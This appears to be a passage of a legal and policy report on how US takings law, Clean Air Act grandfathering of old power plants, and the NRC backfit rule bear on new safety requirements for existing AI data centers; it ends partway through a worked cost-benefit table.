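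The Sixth Circuit's decision in *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville* (2026) allows an owner to sue over an open-ended pause before it ends. Since 2022, Nashville had refused to process a housing developer's permit application while the city planned a road, and the developer said the delay cost about $200,000 a month. In August 2026, the federal appeals court held that the pause was final enough to challenge. It did not decide whether the pause was a taking, which under its earlier cases requires an "extraordinary" delay.

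### Inspectors and equipment on the premises

Owners have much stronger protection when the government makes them admit people or equipment to their property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) considered a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held 6–3, without weighing any factors, that the rule was a taking. The length of the visits affects only the amount of compensation. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Court found a taking because New York had made landlords accept a cable company's equipment, even though it was only a half-inch cable and two small boxes on a roof.

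Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, feared that the ruling would threaten ordinary inspections, from food products to preschools, according to Lewis & Clark Law School. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the government can demand access in return for a benefit such as a permit, license or registration. The demand must have an "essential nexus" and "rough proportionality" to the purpose of the scheme, and the majority thought that most standard safety inspections would meet this test, according to OnLabor's *Property owners win big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*. Roberts's examples included federal inspections of pesticide makers, drug factories and nuclear material.

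This exception applies less clearly to a facility that already has its permits, since the government has no new benefit to offer. The government could make inspections a condition of renewing a permit, or of a new registration that every large data center needs. The owner would then cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could trade for part of the crop, and argue that running computers is no more a government benefit than selling raisins. The government would reply that it is asking to inspect the facility, not to take the chips.

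Regulators can also enter a facility with a warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector who is refused entry needs a warrant, but can get one based on a neutral inspection schedule, without evidence of a violation. The Court exempts only a few closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, and in 2015 it counted four: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Roberts wrote in *Cedar Point* that a search consistent with the Fourth Amendment and state law does not take a property right from the owner.

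The Constitution's protection against a requirement to install monitoring equipment depends a good deal on who owns the equipment. In *Loretto*, a cable company owned the boxes installed on a landlord's building. The Court said its ruling did not affect laws that make landlords provide smoke detectors or fire extinguishers, which the landlords themselves own.

### New costs for old conduct

The due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments allow courts to strike down irrational economic laws, but almost any economic law survives this test. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), coal companies challenged a federal law that made them pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease, including some miners who had left the industry before Congress passed the law. The companies had to prove that Congress had acted in an "arbitrary and irrational way", and they could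 not. The Court found it rational to make those who had profited from the coal bear the cost of the disease. It said it would have hesitated to uphold the law if the aim had been to deter or punish past conduct.

*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) is the main exception. Eastern had left coal mining in 1965. A 1992 law charged it for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before then, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five justices held that the law could not apply to Eastern. Four of them called it a taking. The fifth, Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought that it violated due process but was not a taking, because it took no particular piece of property. The four dissenters agreed with Kennedy that the Takings Clause did not fit. Because the five justices in the majority did not share a reason, *Eastern* is hard to use outside cases much like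 it.

A rule requiring a shutdown system for next year's training runs is far from either case. A law charging a company for damage from a model it trained in 2020 would be closer, but *Usery* suggests that even this law could be constitutional if the charge was meant to cover the cost of the harm.

### Government promises

A new law can make the government liable for damages if it breaks one of the government's own contracts. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset, supervisory goodwill, toward their required capital. A 1989 law ended the practice, and regulators seized two of the three banks that later sued. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held 7–2 that Congress could change the law but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

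A contract of this kind is an agreement in which the government accepts the cost of a change in the rules. An ordinary permit does not do this, but a data center company could negotiate such a contract in a lease of federal land, for example, or in a state incentive deal.

A government promise of confidentiality can also give owners a takings claim, which is particularly relevant to reports on training runs. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that disclosing a pesticide maker's trade secrets could be a taking of its property if the company had submitted them between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted when the law gave no guarantee.

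Private contracts offer less protection. The Constitution bars states, but not Congress, from impairing them. The Hill County data center suit includes a similar claim under the Texas constitution, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). Under the federal test, a state may alter contracts by reasonable means for a legitimate public purpose. In *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light* (1983), the Court upheld a Kansas limit on gas prices partly because the gas supplier knew that its industry was heavily regulated. A long lease of computing capacity is therefore unlikely to block a state rule on how tenants use that capacity.

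### Agencies that change course

Owners who relied on an old policy have an argument against federal agencies that change it, but it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 rather than the Constitution. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Federal Communications Commission had begun treating single, fleeting swear words on television as violations after years of tolerating them. The Court held 5–4 that an agency does not have to prove its new policy better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency must explain itself more fully if the old policy created serious reliance interests.

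In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to set aside the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end a program that shielded from deportation about 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children. It did so partly because the department had not considered how people had built their lives around the program. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the department could consider their reliance and still end the program. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the justices unanimously rejected a claim that the Food and Drug Administration had unlawfully changed its position when it refused to approve flavored vaping liquids.

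An agency that has told data centers for years that they need no shutdown system can therefore reverse its position, but it has to discuss what operators built in the meantime, which Congress would not have to do if it made the same change by statute.

### Three rules for one data center

Suppose the data center approved in 2024 is worth $3 billion with its chips, and the government adopts three new rules for it.

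Suppose an operator must spend $60 million, or 2 percent of its facility's value, on a tested shutdown system. A takings claim would almost certainly fail. In *Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), the Court cited earlier cases with losses of 75 percent and, in *Hadacheck*, 92.5 percent to show that a fall in value alone does not prove a taking. A due process claim would fail too, because the rule is a rational response to a risk. If an agency wrote the rule, the owner would do better to argue that the agency ignored the cost or a cheaper alternative.

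A rule requiring owners to admit inspectors is probably lawful if the inspectors can get warrants, and likely lawful as a condition of registration, subject to the *Horne* argument. Requiring owners to admit monitoring equipment is legally riskier. A government-owned device bolted into the server room would be a taking under *Loretto*, though the compensation owed might be small, since New York normally paid landlords one dollar for the cable equipment in that case. If the operator must buy and own the monitor and send in its readings, the rule looks more like a smoke detector requirement and is less likely to be a taking. A device that reads model weights or code could also raise a trade-secret claim.

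It is uncertain whether a ban on all large training runs at an existing facility would entitle its owner to compensation. A claim of total loss would probably fail because the operator could still run finished models for customers, train smaller ones or rent out the chips. Under *Penn Central*, the result would depend heavily on how much the facility earned from that other work. If income fell by a tenth, the owner would have little chance. If most of the facility's value disappeared, the claim would be worth bringing, although the owner in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* lost more than nine-tenths of his land's value without compensation.

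The government's position would be stronger if it could point to an actual incident, as Ohio could, and weaker if similar data centers nearby were free to keep training. An AI developer renting the chips would have a weaker claim than the owner. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the wartime government took a steel mill's entire output, and a company with a contract to buy some of it received no compensation.

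### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Developers brought several federal constitutional suits against data center moratoria in 2026. Many claim the bans single them out, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. Vorys, a law firm that now represents a developer suing Urbana, Ohio, has argued that a moratorium may also burden interstate commerce, since data centers serve customers across state lines. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News (*Data Center Moratoria Are 'Unconstitutional,' Lawsuits Claim*, 2026) that such suits are fairly cheap to bring, impose real costs on local governments, and will multiply if the early ones succeed.

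Early results are poor for developers. A judge largely dismissed DC BLOX's suit against Nashville, which claimed violations of due process and equal protection. Other developers may also struggle to show which property interest a moratorium takes from them, because the Constitution mostly protects property rights that state law creates. An owner with no vested right under state law therefore often has little for the federal clauses to protect.

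Owners may hope for more protection from the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the Court held that permit conditions set by a legislature are not exempt from the nexus and proportionality tests. Wolf (2026) argues in *Cornerstones and Keystones* that the Roberts Court has been quietly overruling takings precedents by neutralizing or ignoring their essential language.

Still, the Court has left *Penn Central* in place. On March 2, 2026, it declined to hear a water-rights case in which the Washington Legal Foundation had urged it to overhaul regulatory takings law, according to the foundation's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026). In June it ruled unanimously in *Pung v. Isabella County* that a county that sells a home for unpaid taxes at a fair auction owes compensation based on the sale price, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds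 That Taxpayers Are Not Entitled To Receive* (2026). inversecondemnation's *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026), a post by a lawyer for the losing family, treats the ruling as limited to tax sales, so the ruling probably changes little for data centers.

### The Constitution or ordinary legislation?

Ordinary legislation limits most new safety rules more tightly than the Constitution does. The Chatham County developer escaped a moratorium in state court, where it relied on a North Carolina statute and its own vested rights, while DC BLOX's constitutional claims failed in Nashville. Takings claims attracted attention in Hill County, Texas, but K&L Gates thought a central question was whether the county had authority to impose such rules at all.

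Where a vesting statute applies, it also protects the owner more strongly than a takings claim, because it can stop a city from enforcing its rule. A taking usually only requires the government to pay, since courts do not normally block a rule when the owner can sue for compensation, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019).

The strength of either limit depends on who writes the rule. A city must follow state vesting statutes, and a federal agency needs authority from Congress and must explain changes in its policy. Neither restriction binds Congress, and a state legislature can generally rewrite its own vesting statutes. The Constitution is the main constraint on Congress and state legislatures, and it allows them to require the $60 million retrofit now. They would have to budget for compensation if they installed government equipment, eliminated nearly all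 of a facility's value or broke an express promise.

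## What happened when the Clean Air Act exempted existing plants?

In 1970, Congress set national pollution limits for new power plants and left most existing ones to the states, though it probably had the constitutional power to regulate both. Lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out and close, but the limits made replacements so expensive that many owners kept the old plants running. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory et al., 2022) reports that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Federal rules eventually covered these plants, mostly through pollution limits that applied regardless of a plant's age.

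### What Congress exempted

The Clean Air Act of 1970 relied mainly on national air quality standards, which limit the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. Each state had to write a plan for meeting them, and could require as much or as little of a particular power plant as the plan needed. Congress also told the EPA to limit smokestack emissions from new plants. A large coal boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide, a lung irritant and a main cause of acid rain, for each million British thermal units of heat from its coal. An owner could meet that limit by buying low-sulfur coal.

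In 1977 Congress added new source review, which requires a permit and modern pollution controls before anyone builds a large plant or substantially modifies one. In areas that fail the air quality standards, the builder generally must also obtain offsetting cuts from other polluters. Congress also tightened the limits for new coal boilers, and the EPA then required new utility boilers to remove up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from their exhaust. In practice, utilities had to install scrubbers to do this. The EPA estimated in 2003 that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. The permit program and the scrubber rule are legally separate, but Bialek and colleagues study them together as new source review.

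Existing plants needed neither the permit nor the scrubber. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee expected most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old to be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years". Congress treated a modified plant as a new one to stop owners from rebuilding an old plant piece by piece and keeping its exemption.

### When does an old plant count as new?

The modification trigger applies when "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of," a plant increases the amount of a pollutant it emits or causes it to emit a new one. The statute does not specify whether to measure the increase by the hour or by the year, and an owner may have to buy a scrubber under one measure but not the other.

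Suppose an old boiler breaks down often. Its owner replaces the worn parts, and the boiler can then run for more of the year.

| | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide per hour | 1,000 pounds | 1,000 pounds | None |
| Hours run per year | 5,000 | 6,500 | Up 30% |
| Sulfur dioxide per year | 2,500 tons | 3,250 tons | Up 30% |

Under an hourly test, the boiler's emissions have not increased, so it keeps its exemption. Under an annual test, they have risen by 750 tons, far above the EPA's 40-ton threshold for a significant increase in sulfur dioxide, so the owner needs a permit and probably a scrubber. The EPA's rules do not treat running a boiler for longer as a modification on its own, but the extra hours count here because the repairs made them possible.

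The outcome of *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007) depended on this difference. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes at its coal plants in the Carolinas so that the units would last longer and run more hours each day. Bialek and colleagues cite court documents showing that, by the late 1980s, some of Duke's exempt plants had deteriorated so much that they were often or always out of service. To keep some units, Duke spent several times what they had originally cost.

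The government sued Duke in 2000 for not obtaining permits. Two lower courts ruled for the company. Congress had borrowed the 1970 definition of modification for the 1977 program, and the EPA already used an hourly test under the 1970 limits, so the appeals court thought the agency had to use the same test in both programs. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice David Souter wrote that an agency may read the same term differently in different programs, and that the EPA's new source review regulations plainly measured emissions by the year. The case went back to the trial court, and Duke settled in 2015.

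### Routine maintenance

Owners could also keep the exemption if their work on a plant counted as "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", which the EPA's regulations do not treat as a physical change. For years the regulations did not define "routine". Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told a panel that the term is largely "in the eye of the beholder" (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues (2016), *Grandfathering Coal*).

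The leading case on the exemption is *Wisconsin Electric Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990), decided by a federal appeals court in Chicago. It concerned a plant at Port Washington, Wisconsin, whose five coal units dated from 1935 to 1950. The company planned to spend about $87.5 million replacing steam drums, air heaters and other major parts so that the plant could run until 2010. It argued that replacing old parts with similar new ones changed nothing. The court disagreed, reasoning that the company's reading would give old plants "indefinite immunity" from modern standards. It upheld the EPA's method of weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. The EPA had found no utility that had ever done a comparable project.

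However, the company won on how to measure the increase in emissions. The EPA had assumed that the renovated plant would run around the clock all year, which it had never done. The court said the agency could not assume this for a plant that was replacing parts with similar ones. In 1992 the EPA changed its rules so that utilities could compare past emissions with a realistic projection of future ones.

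The five-factor test leaves an owner unsure whether a big repair will need a permit, and for years the government seldom checked. In November 1999, the Justice Department sued seven utility companies on the EPA's behalf, alleging that they had rebuilt old coal plants without permits. One of them, American Electric Power, settled in 2007 and agreed to spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls. Between 1999 and 2015, 275 boilers lost their exemption through settlements of such investigations, according to Bialek and colleagues.

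The administration of George W. Bush tried to replace the uncertain test with a cost threshold. Under a 2003 rule, replacing equipment with its functional equivalent would count as routine if the work cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the whole unit. The owner of a $500 million unit could have spent $100 million on it without a permit, even if annual emissions rose. The federal appeals court in Washington put the rule on hold before it took effect and struck it down in *New York v. EPA* (2006). The court reasoned that Congress had written "any physical change" and that the agency could not ignore the word "any".

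Strict enforcement also had drawbacks. Bialek and colleagues cite a 2012 study by James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, which found that power plants may have avoided worthwhile investments for fear that the EPA would call them modifications. But a 2009 study by Nathaniel Keohane and colleagues found that plants cut their emissions when a lawsuit became likely.

### How much longer did exempt plants run?

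Revesz and the environmental lawyer Jack Lienke explain the delay in replacing old plants in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, an essay drawn from their 2016 book *Struggling for Air*. A utility normally replaces a plant when the savings from running a more efficient one exceed the cost of building it. If only the new plant needs a scrubber, it costs more to build and saves less money, because scrubbers are also expensive to run, so the utility waits longer to replace the old plant. Before 1970, coal plants were expected to operate for about 30 years. By 2012, more than three-quarters of the country's coal capacity was older than that, and nearly a fifth was over 50 years old.

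Those ages do not show how much of the delay came from the exemption, since fuel prices and electricity demand also affect when a plant closes. To try to separate these causes, Bialek and colleagues followed 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants from 1985 to 2017, during which 542 of the boilers retired. No complete federal record listed the exempt boilers, so they worked out each one's status from its size, use and construction date, and contacted some plants directly. They also compiled state sulfur dioxide limits going back to 1970. They left out California, Maine, Ohio and Pennsylvania because those states' rules were too complicated to match to individual plants, which is a significant gap because Ohio and Pennsylvania burned a great deal of coal.

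Exempt boilers ran for fewer hours and were more likely to retire than other boilers, but they were also older and smaller, so a simple comparison would misstate the exemption's effect. The researchers used regressions that controlled for age, size, state limits, the price of pollution permits, local air quality, demand for electricity, and the relative cost of gas and coal. Because owners choose how much sulfur is in their coal partly in response to the rules, the researchers estimated it from the coal available nearby. They also classified each boiler by its initial status, because moving boilers out of the exempt group when an upgrade ended their exemption would have made the result depend on which owners chose to upgrade.

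The revised journal version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that the exemption kept old boilers running, but some of the estimates changed a lot.

| Effect of the exemption | 2022 working paper | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retiring in a given year | 1.5 percentage points lower (84%) | 2.4 percentage points lower (60%) |
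| Running time per year | About 787 hours more | About 1,150 hours more |
| Sulfur dioxide emission rate | 2.05 pounds more per megawatt of capacity for each hour run | Higher |
| Damage from the extra sulfur dioxide | $65 billion in 1998, falling to just over $10 billion in 2017 | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

The 2025 figures imply that about 4 percent of these boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, compared with 1.6 percent with it. If those rates held for twenty years, about 72 of every 100 boilers would still be running with the exemption, and about 44 without it.

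The damage estimate is much less certain. It fell by a factor of 26 between the two versions, and the researchers had already noted in 2022 that their method tended to overstate total damage. The $2.5 billion figure is preferable, but it covers only sulfur dioxide, not the carbon dioxide and other pollution from boilers that would otherwise have closed.

The effects on running time and emissions were smaller for large boilers, and all three effects were smaller in places with strict state limits or poor air quality. The 2022 analysis found that exempt boilers ran about 1,000 extra hours a year until around 2010. After that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. By then, natural gas had become cheap and new federal rules were on the way.

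The study's main weakness is that almost every exempt boiler was older than the boilers it was compared with, so a regression cannot fully separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of older technology. The researchers argue that the age difference makes their estimates too low, because newer boilers are more efficient and should have lasted longer anyway. When they repeated the analysis using only boilers that opened between 1972 and 1994, the effects were smaller but consistent with the main results.

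Earlier studies mostly reached similar conclusions. Randy Nelson and colleagues found in 1993 that utilities had older equipment where regulation was stricter, though they found no link between the equipment's age and its emission rate. In 2020, Daniel Coysh and colleagues compared power plants across countries and found that plants retired later where rules differed more by plant age. But in 1999 Arik Levinson found no significant effect at American printing and paint factories. Cost is a likely reason for the difference, since pollution controls made up 20 to 27 percent of the capital cost of a new coal unit with a scrubber, which gave owners an unusually strong reason to keep old units.

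### Was the exemption a mistake?

Revesz and Lienke think that Congress went too far in 1970 by giving existing plants a nearly complete exemption with no end date. They accept that retrofitting a plant often costs more than designing a new one with controls, and they don't argue that old plants should have met the new standards at once. But Congress could have ended the exemption when a plant turned 30, for example. It could also have followed the approach it took two years later in the Clean Water Act, which gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lax standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new ones. Revesz and Lienke also argue that the exemption did not bring political peace, because the owners of old plants kept lobbying to widen it.

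William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented owners of coal plants, defended the 1970 choice at the 2016 panel. He argued that making every major polluter install controls quickly would have been politically impossible and "economically idiotic", because many of them were not causing any area to fail its air standards. He also pointed out that old plants were never free of regulation, since the states could have ordered controls wherever the air was too dirty.

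Lienke replied that the states often did not. Some set strict limits but failed to enforce them, and when a state did sue, courts tended to give the plant a later deadline. Other plants built taller smokestacks, which reduced pollution nearby but sent sulfur dioxide into neighboring states. In 1977 Congress banned significant pollution of a neighboring state's air, but the EPA did not use its power to enforce the ban until 1996.

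Craig Oren, a law professor at Rutgers, agrees that the exemption almost certainly prolonged the life of old plants. But in *Struggling for Context*, Oren (2016) disputes Revesz and Lienke's account of why Congress created it. He argues that Congress set national limits for new plants because companies might otherwise build in areas with clean air to avoid strict controls elsewhere, and cities would then resist strict controls for fear of losing jobs. Existing plants did not pose this problem because they could not easily move. Senators expected the air quality standards to deal with them, and wrote in their report that existing polluters should "meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

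Oren also thinks Congress could not have foreseen the result. In 1970 utilities were switching from coal to oil and planning nuclear plants. The 1973 Arab oil embargo pushed them back toward coal, and the nuclear industry stalled after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Scientists in 1970 did not yet understand how far sulfur dioxide travels, and nobody knew that Congress would in effect require scrubbers in 1977. The politics were also difficult, because the chairmen of the Senate and House committees responsible for the bill both came from West Virginia, a coal state.

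His last objection is that a duty to regulate old plants might have achieved little. The Clean Water Act of 1972 required the EPA to set standards for power plants' cooling water intakes, which kill fish, but the agency did not set them until 2004. The same statute also supports Revesz and Lienke's side, since its standards for existing factories eliminated most pollution from industrial pipes.

Oren makes a good case that the lawmakers of 1970 were not careless. The case is weaker as a defense of the exemption's lack of an end date. Even without foreseeing acid rain or scrubbers, Congress could have required old plants to comply by the age at which everyone expected them to close. A legislature that exempts existing facilities today also knows how the Clean Air Act's exemption turned out.

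### The 1990 cap on sulfur dioxide

In 1990, Congress limited sulfur dioxide emissions from the old plants without repealing their exemption from new source review. It capped the power industry's total emissions of the gas at about half their 1980 level and divided the total into one-ton allowances. The program covered the largest and dirtiest plants from 1995, and nearly all fossil-fuel units above 25 megawatts from 2000. A plant that emitted 10,000 tons and held 6,000 allowances had to cut 4,000 tons or buy allowances from companies that had cut more than required.

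Existing plants still got most of their allowances free, in proportion to the fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987, while a new plant generally had to buy its own. But owners kept receiving allowances after a plant closed, so they had no reason to keep an old boiler running just to collect them. Each ton emitted also cost money, even for a company with plenty of free allowances, because it used up an allowance the company could have sold.

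Some old plants installed scrubbers and others switched to low-sulfur coal. The power industry's sulfur dioxide emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. The cap contributed to this decline, but so did cheaper rail transport of low-sulfur coal from the West and stricter EPA rules, added later, for pollution that crosses state lines. Still, no one had to decide whether a repair was routine or a plant was new under the 1990 program, because it regulated the tons of pollution that plants emitted from then on. A rule on future training runs could similarly apply to both old and new data centers.

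Later rules also applied to old plants, including the EPA's 2012 standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants, which led owners to spend billions of dollars on controls. Bumpers put the cost of scrubbers for a 600-megawatt coal plant at about $500 million, and said few owners could justify spending that much when new gas plants were so cheap to run. Together, the rules and cheap gas led owners to close many plants that had run decades past their expected lives. But the 1990 cap took effect 25 years after Congress first exempted old plants.

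### Faster permits for data centers

Since 2025 the EPA has been narrowing what new source review requires, partly to help companies build AI data centers. Most directly, it is relaxing the traditional requirement that developers get a permit before beginning permanent construction. In September 2025, the agency issued guidance that lets them put up foundations, structural steel and outside walls while they wait for the permit, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. They still cannot install generators or other equipment that emits pollution, or the foundations and pipes for that equipment. In May, EPA (2026) proposed a regulation that would let builders of data centers, power plants and factories start on parts that emit nothing, including certain cement pads, wiring and piping.

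*Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, a campaign letter from the environmental group NRDC Action Fund, argues that regulators will find it very hard to refuse a permit once a developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished site. That pressure would be mainly political, because spending money before getting an air permit does not give a developer a right to the permit, just as spending $2 million on roads and drains gave Avco no right to build houses. The EPA had planned to finish the regulation by September 2026, but it was still a proposal when Axios reported on the agency's plans on September 10 (Harder (2026), *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*).

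Other changes make it easier to alter an existing plant without setting off the modification trigger. Suppose a project adds 60 tons of sulfur dioxide a year from one unit and removes 30 tons from another. At the first step of its review, the EPA used to count only the 60 tons, which exceeds the 40-ton threshold. A 2020 rule lets the owner count the reduction too, so the increase is 30 tons and the review ends there. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in July 2026, according to Liskow & Lewis' *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s NSR “Project Emissions Accounting” Rule* (2026). Opponents can still challenge how the EPA applies the rule to particular projects.

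The *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, a bill in the U.S. House, would undo most of what the government won in *Duke Energy*. A change would count as a modification only if it raised the plant's maximum hourly emissions above the highest rate the plant could have reached in the previous ten years. The refurbished boiler in the example would keep its exemption even though it emitted 750 more tons a year. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 28 to 23 in January 2026, and in April it joined the list of bills awaiting a vote of the full House.

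Many data center developers now generate their own power on site, often with gas turbines. The EPA's January 2026 standards for new turbines reduced the requirements for some temporary units, according to Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). Harder reported that the agency was also considering whether to treat some portable turbines as mobile equipment, which could exempt them from the permits that fixed plants need. A lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI over turbines near the Tennessee-Mississippi border depends partly on that question.

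Developers can also avoid the stricter permit by keeping a project's permitted emissions below the threshold for a major source. One Texas permit for the developer VoltaGrid limits emissions of nitrogen oxides to 49.97 tons a year, just under the 50-ton threshold. Environmental groups gave notice in July 2026 that they intended to sue, alleging that companies divide or limit projects to stay under the threshold. The EPA has proposed to drop the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller sources, which would leave those requirements to state and local regulators.

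In July 2026, EPA issued guidance that the 1990 cap does not apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid (EPA, 2026). The cap, which finally reached coal boilers from the 1950s, therefore does not cover a new off-grid gas plant that supplies a data center.

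## How does the US nuclear regulator decide when an old reactor must be upgraded?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks at how much safety an upgrade would add, whereas under the Clean Air Act an old power plant's duties depended largely on whether its owner had altered it. The NRC must order an upgrade, whatever the cost, if the reactor would otherwise fall short of adequate protection, the minimum level of safety that the law requires. It also need not weigh cost when it enforces rules that already apply to the reactor. It can require any other upgrade only if the upgrade would make the public substantially safer and be worth its cost.

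The NRC limits its own power to impose such backfits through section 50.109 of its regulations, known as the backfit rule.

### The procedure

eCFR's *Backfitting* gives the current text of the rule. NRC staff who want a change at a licensed reactor work through it roughly as follows.

1. They decide whether the change is a backfit. It is one if a new rule, or a new staff interpretation of an old rule, would make the owner modify the plant, its design, or the procedures and organization needed to run it. For an operating reactor, the rule or interpretation must be newer than the operating license.
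2. They check whether the owner already owes the change under its license, an existing NRC rule or order, or its own written commitments. If so, the cost test does not apply.
3. They ask whether the reactor needs the change for adequate protection. If so, the NRC must order it, and the cost test does not apply. Nor does it apply when the NRC redefines how much protection is adequate.
4. For any other change, they write an analysis. The NRC can order the change only if it would bring a "substantial increase" in public safety or national security that justifies the cost at that facility.

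In the step 4 analysis, staff consider the price of equipment, the cost of shutting the reactor down for the work, the radiation employees would receive, and whether the added complexity could make the plant less safe. They also consider whether the plant's age or design makes the change impractical.

Staff who rely on an exception must still put their reasons in writing, though in an emergency they can do so after the order. If several methods would provide adequate protection, the owner normally chooses among them. If the NRC has to choose, it may take cost into account.

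The backfit rule covers operating procedures as well as equipment, so it protects owners more broadly than a building permit does. *Backfitting Guidelines*, an NRC handbook (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), explains that the rule does not cover optional measures, requirements that Congress imposes by statute, or requests for information. For most information requests, staff only have to show that the possible safety benefit justifies the burden of answering. If data centers had a similar rule, a duty to report large training runs would probably count as an information request, while a requirement to install a tested shutdown system would be a backfit.

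Owners can appeal at several points, arguing that staff have imposed a backfit without calling it one, that an exception does not apply, or that a change is not worth its cost.

### How cost came into the rule

The first backfit rule, issued in 1970, let the regulator order an upgrade that would provide "substantial, additional protection" but did not explain how to judge whether an upgrade would do so. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission complained that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, by contrast, the head of an NRC task force wrote that past backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some cases have reduced safety.

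Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) that the staff had largely worked around the rule. Staff did not analyze whether individual backfits would substantially improve safety, but raised questions while reviewing a utility's application for an operating license. The utility usually made the change, because delaying a plant's opening cost more than complying.

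Two utilities spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to measure a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction, but the NRC later decided that accidents involving the chemical posed no significant risk to the public. A new testing requirement for backup diesel generators made the generators less reliable. The industry estimated that backfits had cost as much as $90 million at each of the 35 oldest plants.

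In 1981 the NRC set up a committee of senior managers to review proposed backfits, but staff continued to impose some without review because they disagreed about what counted as a backfit. A new rule in October 1985 defined the term more precisely, required a written analysis and added the cost test.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, sued the NRC, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allows it to consider cost when deciding on a backfit. The D.C. Circuit ruled for UCS in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) but rejected that argument. Judge Abner Mikva wrote that one section of the act requires adequate protection, and the NRC may not consider cost in setting or enforcing that level. Another section allows the NRC to require more safety than that, and there it may weigh costs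 as strictly as it likes.

The court struck down the whole 1985 rule because it did not keep costs out of decisions about adequate protection. The NRC had told the court that it would weigh costs if it ever raised the level of protection that counted as adequate. Judge Mikva wrote that the judges suspected the agency of making the rule vague on purpose.

Mikva relied partly on *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), in which unions challenged a construction permit for a reactor. The unions feared that regulators would find it hard to refuse an operating license once the company had invested heavily in the plant. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that regulators could not consider that investment, and that the company was building "at its own risk". The company's spending gave it no vested right to run the reactor, unlike a developer's spending under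 a building permit.

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to keep cost out of every decision about adequate protection, and UCS sued again. UCS argued that cost could still influence those decisions unless the rule contained objective criteria for telling necessary upgrades from extra ones. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), but left UCS free to challenge particular decisions. The NRC therefore still relies largely on its own judgment to decide which upgrades are necessary and which are extra.

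### What a safer reactor is worth

The NRC uses the person-rem to compare safety with money in its cost test. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, mostly from natural and medical sources. If a thousand people each receive 0.01 rem, together they receive 10 person-rem.

NRC guidance from 2022 values each person-rem avoided at $5,200. The NRC calculates this by multiplying the value of preventing one death, roughly $9 million, by the estimated chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer, a little under 6 in 10,000. The guidance is still in use. A radiation rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 refers to the guidance's assumptions for weighing costs against public doses, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

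Suppose a reactor has 20 years left to run, and an $8 million retrofit would cut its yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000. If the accident would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem, the retrofit would avert an average of 50 person-rem a year.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Dose averted over 20 years | 1,000 person-rem |
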